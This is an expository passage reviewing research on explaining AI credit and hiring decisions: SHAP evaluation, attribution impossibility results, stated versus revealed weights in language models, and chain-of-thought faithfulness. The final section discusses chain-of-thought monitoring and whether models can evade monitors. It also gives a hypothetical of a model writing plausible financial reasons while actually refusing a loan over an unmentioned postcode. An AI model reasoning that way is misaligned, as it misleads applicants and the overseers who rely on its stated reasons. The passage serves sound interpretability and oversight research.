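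Removal tests work badly when factors are redundant. In the "or" example, removing either factor alone leaves the output at 1, so a correct attribution looks wrong until both are removed. The scores also depend on the neutral value, as SHAP values do. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing that value changed the ranking of six attribution methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. According to its full title, it also optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves. When a method is optimised for a score, a high score is weaker evidence that its ranking is right in any other sense.

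Replacing factors also produces strange inputs, and the output may fall because the input is strange. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked factors from all the training data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But the new model may rely on different factors than the original. If a lender's file lists the same missed payment twice, a model trained without one copy will use the other and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the removed copy. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that some attribution methods score well when researchers remove the most important factors first and badly when they start with the least important.

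In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran a cruder test, replacing an image model's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the attributions. Some methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture, so their highlights can't have depended much on what the model had learned. The test is good at catching bad methods, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method can be trusted. A procedure that scrambled the parameters into arbitrary numbers would also pass, because its results would change completely after randomization.

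The remaining option is to build a case where the right answer is known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models and formulas for the correct contributions relative to a stated baseline. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on synthetic images, time series and tables, and reported "significant limitations". Their images were silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak and wings. They defined a part's true importance as the drop in output when they removed it. The dataset they started from already had birds with missing parts among its training examples, so removing a part wouldn't produce anything unfamiliar to the model.

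This fixes the strange-input problem, but the "true" importance is the answer to one particular question. By the same definition, income and guarantor both have a true importance of zero under the "or" rule, and SHAP's 0.5 would be an error. The mismatch is greater for the tables, where Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured true importance by lowering a factor one step on a scale of 100, while several of the methods used zero as their comparison value. Some of the reported limitations may come from comparing answers to different questions.

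Researchers also apply SHAP to patterns inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) made small edits to text and checked whether SHAP's attributions picked out the patterns that the edits had affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something and 0.520, close to chance, when it removed something. However, the study had only 100 pairs of texts, and its measure of what each edit did to the model was imperfect.

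### When methods disagree

Because these methods involve so many choices, they often give different answers for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), interviewed data scientists and found that 84% had run into this in their daily work. They also developed measures of disagreement, such as whether two methods pick the same top factors and rank them in the same order. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey, the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5 for six methods on four tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure is secondhand, and Sarpong and Commey describe other results loosely, so it is better taken as a rough indication.

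Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the smoothed "or" rule, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients gives 0.5, and both are computed correctly. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summary statistics. The mean and the median of a list of incomes differ without either being a mistake, but people who quote one should know what it measures. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers on explanation methods rarely discuss what the explanations measure.

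*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This could be worthwhile if it produces simpler models, but it also removes a warning sign, because agreement no longer provides independent confirmation once a developer has trained for it.

Some critics think SHAP in particular measures the wrong thing. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argue that even exactly computed Shapley values can rank irrelevant factors above relevant ones. In this line of work, roughly, a factor is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Income alone is such a set under the "or" rule, and so is the guarantor. This standard is clear, and it is the right one for someone who wants to know which facts sufficed. But SHAP averages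 over cases where the facts were different, so the two should be expected to disagree sometimes, and the critics' examples don't show that SHAP fails to measure what it is meant to measure.

The same method can also rank the inputs differently after the lender retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This is the overlap problem from scorecards again, but here a new random seed is enough to change the main factor, even with the same data. They propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps flipping. That seems sensible for describing what the data support, but only one model refused the applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

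### The impossibility theorem

In the loan example, the same contributions could come from two rules that react in opposite ways to losing the guarantor. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that this is a general problem.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each factor, each factor's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

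The proof also depends on two assumptions about the setting. First, the factor must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some comparison cases must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would carry over to discrete factors with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any way the user might want to test for near the applicant and consist of a couple of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

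Now a user looks at the attribution and tries to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that a little more income would raise the applicant's score, or that it would lower it. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the user correctly identifies each kind of model, in the worst case over the whole class. Then

$$\text{Specificity}\le 1-\text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves equality, so the attribution has added nothing that the user can rely on.

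The idea of the proof can be shown with a single factor, income. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models both give the applicant 60% and both average 60% over past applicants, income's contribution is zero in each. Yet at the applicant's income, one model's curve may be rising and the other's falling, since the rest of each curve can be shaped to keep the average at 60%. Conversely, income's contribution can differ between two models that are identical near the applicant, because their scores differ at incomes far from the applicant's.

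A worst case over all neural networks might be irrelevant to the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded what the model did, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because both the tasks and these methods concern small changes. None of the methods did well on images.

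They recommend deciding on the question and then querying the model many times. To check whether ten factors affect the output, an investigator varies them at random within a small range and sees whether the output moves by more than a chosen threshold. About 20,000 queries would detect an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, for a 5% change in the factors, a 1% threshold and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of factors. A bank can easily run 20,000 queries on its own model, but an applicant may be unable to.

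Later papers have sometimes overstated the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem limits what people can infer from such contributions, but they remain valid as a division of the gap in output between this case and the comparison cases.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is closer to a reply. It objects that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated functions and offer no clear way forward, and it presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated factors. The first objection is debatable, since the counterexamples in the original proof are only piecewise linear. The paper is more useful where it assigns credit to groups of factors and proves a positive result for them. Under the "or" rule, income and guarantor as a group would get 1, and removing the group changes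 the decision from approval to refusal, so the two questions have the same answer again. However, a group's score doesn't show how its members combine.

### Language models as translators

A table of SHAP values means little to most applicants, so lenders are interested in having a language model put it into words. Geng and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on their LendingClub loans, using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took the reference rankings from the weights of a logistic regression and from SHAP values for boosted trees.

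In the first version, the language model received the ranking of all 24 factors and was told to copy it without adding any explanation. One of the 3,000 outputs contained an error, where Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a factor's name. This is reassuring about copying, but a letter to an applicant also has to get the directions and sizes of the factors' effects right, and the experiment didn't include any prose.

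In the second version, the language model received the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, and had to guess the four most important factors. The table gives the average share of the true top four that the model identified. Random guessing would identify 16.7% on average.

| | Logistic regression, no examples | With two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | With two examples |
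|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, three of the six results are below chance, probably because the language models' general ideas about credit conflicted with the reference ranking. The reference ranking may also be part of the problem, because it measures logistic contributions from zero. If the credit scores entered the formula unscaled, a score of 680 would look like a major factor for nearly everyone.

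Two worked examples helped, especially with the logistic regression, but some of that gain could come from imitation. One of the example answers lists annual income, the highest and lowest credit scores and the loan's sub-grade. These are also the top four factors in the sample ranking that Geng and colleagues give for the copying task, so a language model that repeated the example would have got that borrower entirely right.

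These were not the strongest language models available in 2026, and a newer one might produce better guesses. They would still be guesses, because the borrower's data don't contain the credit model's rule. For future work, Geng and colleagues propose a harder test in which a language model receives the borrower's data and a deliberately shuffled ranking. The test would show whether the model reports that ranking or substitutes its own ranking of what matters in credit.

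## The weights a language model states and the weights its choices reveal

Geng and colleagues asked language models to explain decisions that a separate credit model had made. When a language model makes the decisions itself, an investigator can ask for its weights and compare the answer with its behaviour. The weights the model reports are its stated weights, and those the investigator estimates from its decisions on many varied cases are its revealed weights. Black-box access is enough to obtain both, provided the operator allows thousands of queries.

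### Recovering weights from decisions

To estimate revealed weights, an investigator systematically varies the factors in a case, collects a decision on each version, and fits a regression to the results. To separate overlapping factors, such as a software developer's experience and price, the investigator can write the cases so that every level of experience appears equally often with every price. The weight of experience is then the difference between the average scores at two levels of experience.

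Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this with data from a large European marketplace for freelancers. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project briefs, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale for the probability of hiring. They then fitted

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_j$$

where each $x_j$ marks one departure from a reference candidate. This candidate is a man with a European name, a master's degree, the required skills and experience, the requested daily rate and a strong record on the platform.

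| Departure from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, but the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | about 0 |

This weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in the scores. A random forest, which can represent interactions between factors, explained only slightly more, 93%, so Gemini behaved almost as if it were using a scorecard.

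The published figures imply that the experience requirement alone produces roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores, so a formula could account for most of it and still describe the smaller weights badly. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a formula that explains 90% of the variance still has a typical error of about 0.4 points for an individual candidate. That is more than the penalty for having closely related skills instead of the exact ones. The formula therefore describes Gemini's general policy better than it explains one candidate's score.

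An average weight can also hide differences between groups. Arabic names had almost no effect on the average score, but having no record on the platform lowered the scores of candidates with Arabic names by 0.068 points more than those of candidates with European names, while a lack of experience lowered them by 0.071 points less. These differences are small, but they make the statement "the name did not count" false for many individual candidates, even though it is true on average. Weights also depend on how the investigator asks for the decision. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and sociodemographic factors had more influence.

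The same method works for factors that are harder to define. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and labelled every recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards four values, such as the patient's autonomy. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices of 12 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, and of 25 physicians. For 10 of the 12 models, they could rule out equal weights on the four values. But these weights depend on the labels, which are more open to dispute than a factor such as years of experience in a hiring profile. When other physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels.

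The language models often mentioned values on both sides of a dilemma, but in about four-fifths of the cases, most models gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A reader who saw only the values they mentioned would have had little idea how lopsided the weighing was.

### Naming the factor that mattered most

Freedman and Toni (2026) compared revealed weights with what language models reported in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Each problem offers two options described by four factors, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the factors are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and there are similar sets for public policies and software. Each option is better than the other on at least one factor, so every choice involves a trade-off. The language model must pick an option and name the single most important factor for that choice, so a complete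 answer might be "A. Safety."

There were 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing in each theme. Freedman and Toni showed each problem in four versions that changed the order of the factors and swapped the options, and ran each version three times. They used four models, each in two settings with more or less reasoning before the answer. For each theme and setting, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f$$

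where *p* is the probability of choosing option A and $d_f$ is A's advantage on factor *f*, from −2 (low against high) to 2. The contribution of a factor is $\beta_f d_f$. The main driver is the factor that contributes most towards the option the formula predicts.

Here is an invented example, with $\beta_0$ equal to zero.

| | Weight | A's advantage | Contribution towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | +1 | +1.0 |
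| Safety | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Durability | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.6, which means a 65% chance of choosing A. Safety contributes the most, but it favours B, so durability is the main driver. A language model that answered "efficacy", the factor with the largest weight in general, would count as wrong.

The formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. Formulas that gave every factor the same weight predicted 69.2%, so the fitted weights capture something about the language models. But the factor the language model named was the main driver only 61.0% of the time. The averages over the three themes vary a lot between models.

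| | Choice predicted, less reasoning | Choice predicted, more reasoning | Named factor matched, less reasoning | Named factor matched, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

More reasoning was associated with better reports in three of the four models. Ministral was the exception, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Across individual themes, the match ranged from 36.8% (GPT-5-nano on software, with less reasoning) to 85.2% (GPT-5-mini on policy, with more reasoning).

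Freedman and Toni also asked the same language model, in a fresh conversation, to rate how decisive each factor was without making a choice. Leaving out ties between the options, the highest-rated factor was the main driver 61.3% of the time. The language models apparently were no better at explaining a choice when they had just made it.

Two checks suggest that the revealed weights are meaningful. In the first, the researchers replaced durability in the drug problems with an irrelevant factor, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The language models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, and the formulas picked it as the main driver in at most 1.6%. In the second, called occlusion, they removed one factor or set it to "medium" for both options. For GPT-5-mini on drugs, hiding a factor with a larger revealed weight changed more choices. Two other combinations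 of model and theme gave broadly the same result.

### How much of the gap is the formula's own error

The formula only estimates what moved a choice, so errors in the formula might explain some of the 39% disagreement. Its additive form doesn't seem to be the cause. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One let a two-step advantage count for more or less than twice a one-step advantage, and the other estimated a separate probability for each combination of advantages. The named factor still matched the main driver between 60.5% and 61.0% of the time. The alternatives also predicted choices hardly any better, so many of the wrong predictions probably come from the language models' inconsistency across repeated runs and reordered prompts.

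The rule for the main driver is more of a problem. When the formula predicts A and the language model chooses B, which happens 19.6% of the time, the rule selects a factor that favours A. The language model will presumably name a factor that favours B, so the two can't match even if the report is honest. If all of those cases are mismatches, the named factor matched the main driver in about 76% of the remaining cases (61.0 divided by 80.4).

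On the other hand, guessing would also do better than the 25% that four factors might suggest. A language model could ignore its own decision process and name any factor on which the chosen option is better, and often there is only one. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, this strategy would match the main driver at least 59% of the time when the formula predicts the choice correctly, or about 48% overall. On average, the reports do only slightly better than 48%. GPT-5-nano's 36.8% on software is well below it, and the formula's errors can't explain a gap that large, because the formula predicted 86.5% of the model's choices in that setting.

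Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the top two factors contributed almost equally. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option that the language model chose. The named factor differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. An applicant probably has little reason to complain if a lender names one of two nearly equal factors, but more reason if the lender names one that was clearly secondary.

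The best evidence comes from the 314 cases in the three occlusion experiments where the report and the formula gave different factors. Removing the formula's factor changed the language model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the factor the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed on a rerun anyway, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The difference favours the formula, although the named factors clearly had some effect too.

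The gap also appeared in a six-factor task about cybersecurity plans for a hospital. The driver again depended on the option actually chosen, so mispredicted choices are not a problem here. GPT-5-mini's answers matched the driver 64.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B's 56.0%. Some decline would be expected with more factors to choose from, even if a language model's self-knowledge were the same.

### Training a language model to report its weights

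These experiments can only estimate a language model's weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained known weights into the models first. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a condo, and gave each five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth might dislike high ceilings and care only a little about floor space. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices per character, none of which mentioned the weights.

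After this training, the revealed weights correlated with the intended ones at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each factor on a character's behalf. The stated weights correlated with the revealed weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Both correlations are well above zero, but at .54, one set of weights accounts for only 29% of the variance in the other.

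Guesses about what people usually want explain very little of the result. Random weights are hard to guess, but fine-tuning might have left some of the language models' original, common-sense preferences in place. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had not seen the example choices. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights at only .10 and −.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

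Next, the researchers trained the language models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested the models on new characters whose preferences had never been part of the training, asking, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training had not instilled the weights behind these choices, but the correlation still rose, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

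The improvement on uninstilled weights is the most useful result for auditing a real system, since a lender's language model won't come with a list of its true weights. It is also harder to interpret. Uninstilled preferences probably follow common sense, so another language model might guess them fairly well, and the original-model control doesn't rule that out. Some of the gain could also come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100.

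Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the language models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth in a certain way. The model could then report accurately without drawing on the process that produces its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same possibility, describing it as retrieving a stored fact instead of monitoring a decision. The difference may not matter to an auditor while the reports are accurate. But if later training changed the choices and not the stored description, the reports would become false without warning.

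In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a replication on newer, open models, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that accurate reports can lag far behind accurate choices. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 100 characters. Models of every size learned the choices, with correlations of around .9 between revealed and intended weights, but only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of learning to report its new weights. In a separate, lighter training run of that model, the two abilities developed at different times.

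| Training steps | Revealed against intended weights | Stated against revealed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

Testing only the decisions would have shown a modest improvement between these two points, while the reports went from nearly useless to fairly good. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to point the wrong way. Among the Gemma-4 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested, only the largest, with 31 billion parameters, developed strong self-reports, and it did so without the delay. Larger models may report their preferences more accurately, but two model families are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers tested only preferences they had trained into the models.

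### Questions about factors in general

All these comparisons depend on asking the language model about the same thing the investigator measured. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences from tables of figures. They asked each model whether the impact of each numerical factor would be positive, neutral or negative. Then, for 250 cases, they calculated each factor's SHAP values, which estimate its contribution to the predictions, and correlated them with the factor's own values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral.

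With three possible labels, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives average agreement over the three tasks.

| | Label only | Label with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Each percentage is based on only 47 factors, so a difference of a few points means little. If one direction is much more common than the others, the 33% baseline is also too low, because a language model could beat it by giving the same label every time.

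More importantly, AlMarri and colleagues ask the language model what impact a factor "will have on the classification task" without showing it a case or a decision. The model can answer from general knowledge about bankruptcies, without considering its own behaviour. The word "positive" is also ambiguous, because high profits are good for a company but lower its probability of bankruptcy, which the task calls the positive outcome. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the factor names influenced the answers, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. So the low agreement is good evidence against using such general answers to explain individual decisions, but weaker evidence that a language model can't explain a decision it has just made.

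A companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that question because its prompts request a short explanation with each estimated probability of repayment, as well as the general labels. It also found the language models' explanations often didn't match their SHAP values.

For the loan data, the SHAP calculation took about 440 calls to the language model per case, because it used four random orders of the factors, 22 evaluations in each order, and five comparison cases for each evaluation. Explaining 250 cases took 110,000 calls per model. Freedman and Toni used 4,800 answers to fit the weights for one model setting and theme, about as many calls as 11 SHAP explanations would take. However, their regression describes a general policy and relies on carefully designed cases, whereas SHAP can start from a real applicant.

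Studies of broad principles also suffer from mismatched questions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked language models general questions and then gave them concrete choices. The gap between the answers and the choices averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. But one general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the concrete version tells the model to be Peter and choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could say yes to the first and choose the richer candidate in the second without contradicting itself.

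### How well people know their own weights

People also report their own weights imperfectly. In an influential 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found more self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between options with nine factors, either homes to rent or films, and then reported their weights. Stated and revealed weights correlated at an average of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films.

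About half the participants in the home studies used only one factor, which is easy to report accurately. Without them, the averages were still .75 and .82. The film study's average without its single-factor participants was .52. Morris and colleagues also blame part of the earlier pessimism on the formulas researchers fitted. Older studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted factors, but this was the best description of only 40% of the participants. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single factor. Someone who correctly reported a shortcut could look mistaken when researchers compared the report with a weighted sum. The same could happen to a language model, although Gemini's hiring scores and the choices in Freedman and Toni's problems seem to fit a weighted sum fairly well.

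Plunkett and colleagues say that their trained language models report their weights about as accurately as people do, and cite .80 as the best human result. But Morris and colleagues' own best average is .86. The comparison is also inexact because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the language-model figure pools the weights of many characters. In addition, people remembered their choices and could have inferred their weights from them, which the language models couldn't do.

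To see how much such inference could explain, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to guess the weights accurately. The participants' reports were more accurate than these guesses, which suggests that the participants knew something their choices didn't show. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by giving one model's choices to a second model and asking the second for the weights. If its guesses were as accurate as the first model's self-report, an auditor could learn as much about the weights from the record of decisions.

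## Whether the written reasoning produces the decision

The self-reports in the previous section came after the choice or in a separate conversation. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could help produce the answer, but the order alone doesn't establish that it does. For example, a language model can write two paragraphs about an applicant's finances and then refuse the loan because of the postcode.

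### How a model writes its reasoning and uses it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If $P$ is the prompt (here, the application and the question), $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the tokens of the chain of thought $C$, and $A$ is the answer, the probability of the whole response is

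$$p(C,A\mid P)=\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(c_t\mid P,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})\Big]\,p(A\mid P,C)$$

The last term contains both $P$ and $C$, so when the model writes "refuse", it can use the sentence it has just written about a missed payment. It can also draw directly on the application, using the missed payment recorded there or a postcode that the reasoning never mentions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text can still be indispensable. In a transformer, each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token, which enters the first layer as input on the next pass.

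Suppose a model can carry out at most three dependent steps in one pass, and it has to work out a loan balance after 12 months, where each month's balance depends on the one before. It can't reach month 12 in one pass, but it can write down the balance for month three, read that number back in, and continue from there. If someone changed the written number, the final balance would probably change too.

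The loan decision in the first section is much easier. It takes one doubling, one division by four and a comparison with a cutoff, which a current model could probably do in a single pass. The model might settle on "refuse" while reading the application, then write reasons that lead to "refuse". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces when the conclusion is already certain. The paper points out that such reasoning can still be faithful. If the missed payment did cause the refusal, "refused because of a missed payment" is true, even though writing it had no effect on the decision.

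### When the model can't do without the text

Korbak and colleagues argue that any task with a long enough series of dependent steps forces a transformer to write out some of its working. They expect people to be able to read that working, because the model learned to write from human language. Emmons and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the view that on difficult tasks the written steps are part of the computation, and that some kinds of misconduct need enough planning to count as difficult.

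This is a good argument that *some* of the working must appear. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that all of the relevant working appears, or that the incriminating part does. A model could also use words with meanings that people can't decode. Fewer tasks need written working as models learn to do more in a single pass, and designs that pass intermediate results along as numbers instead of words could remove the need for it altogether.

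Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in writing. A model may write out its reasons for an easy task because training has made that its usual behaviour, even though nothing in its structure requires it to. Many credit and hiring decisions are probably easy in this sense. Gemini's hiring scores, for instance, were close to a weighted sum of a few factors, which doesn't require a long series of dependent steps. A lender that asks a model to reconstruct an applicant's income from two years of bank statements has more reason to rely on the written reasoning, at least for the reconstruction.

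### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. Causal relevance means that each step must affect the answer. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion must come from the reasoning rather than from something else. Completeness means that the reasoning must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation. Soundness means that the reasoning must follow the relevant standards, such as logic or the law.

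A chain of thought can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose the model reads its own sentence about the missed payment and counts it against the applicant, but also counts the postcode. The sentence is relevant and the refusal depends on it, but the reasoning is incomplete because it omits the postcode. An applicant who reads it would learn only about the missed payment.

Soundness fits less easily with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues describe all four as jointly necessary, but also say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly. An accurate account of bad reasoning is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, so it seems clearer to treat soundness as a judgement about the decision.

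A careful reader can find some failures without access to the model. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment and gets the correct total of 30 cm. The written steps don't lead to the answer, so the 13 must have come from something else. The postcode case is harder to detect because nothing in the text looks wrong.

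Barez and colleagues also studied how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, from April 2024 to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract. Their software extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, including the abstract, the conclusion and the sentences around words such as "interpretability". GPT-4o then assigned each paper to one of five levels, based mainly on which of its claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. In 18.6% of the papers, a method depended on chains of thought reflecting that computation, and in another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment did, for the total of 21.7% that Barez and colleagues report.

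That figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with GPT-4o about ten that it had put in the top two levels. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 there, the same rate as in the full set, nearly half of those labels were wrong by the researcher's standard. The true share would be around 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the disagreements were about papers that use chains of thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that they explain anything.

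The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), where the researchers added further checks. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers for a comparison.

### Editing the reasoning

If a model's answer comes from its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues based four tests on this idea in 2023. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

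**Cutting the reasoning short.** The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points, from before the first sentence to near the end, and asked the model for its answer. A changed answer shows that the missing part made a difference. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it without that part, but may still use the part when it is there.

**Inserting an error.** Another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The other model changed 24% to 20%, and the original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the answer options was 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

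When the answer follows the error like this, the model has evidently used the text, though it may have used other information too. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the text, the error may not have mattered, or the model may have detected the error. For example, if someone changes "missed a payment" to "missed no payments" in the reasoning about a loan, a careful model would check the claim against the application and still refuse the loan. The test would count this as evidence that the model ignored its written reasoning.

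The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The columns for changed answers show averages over every point where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| | Changed after a cut | Changed after an error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
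| ARC Challenge (school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

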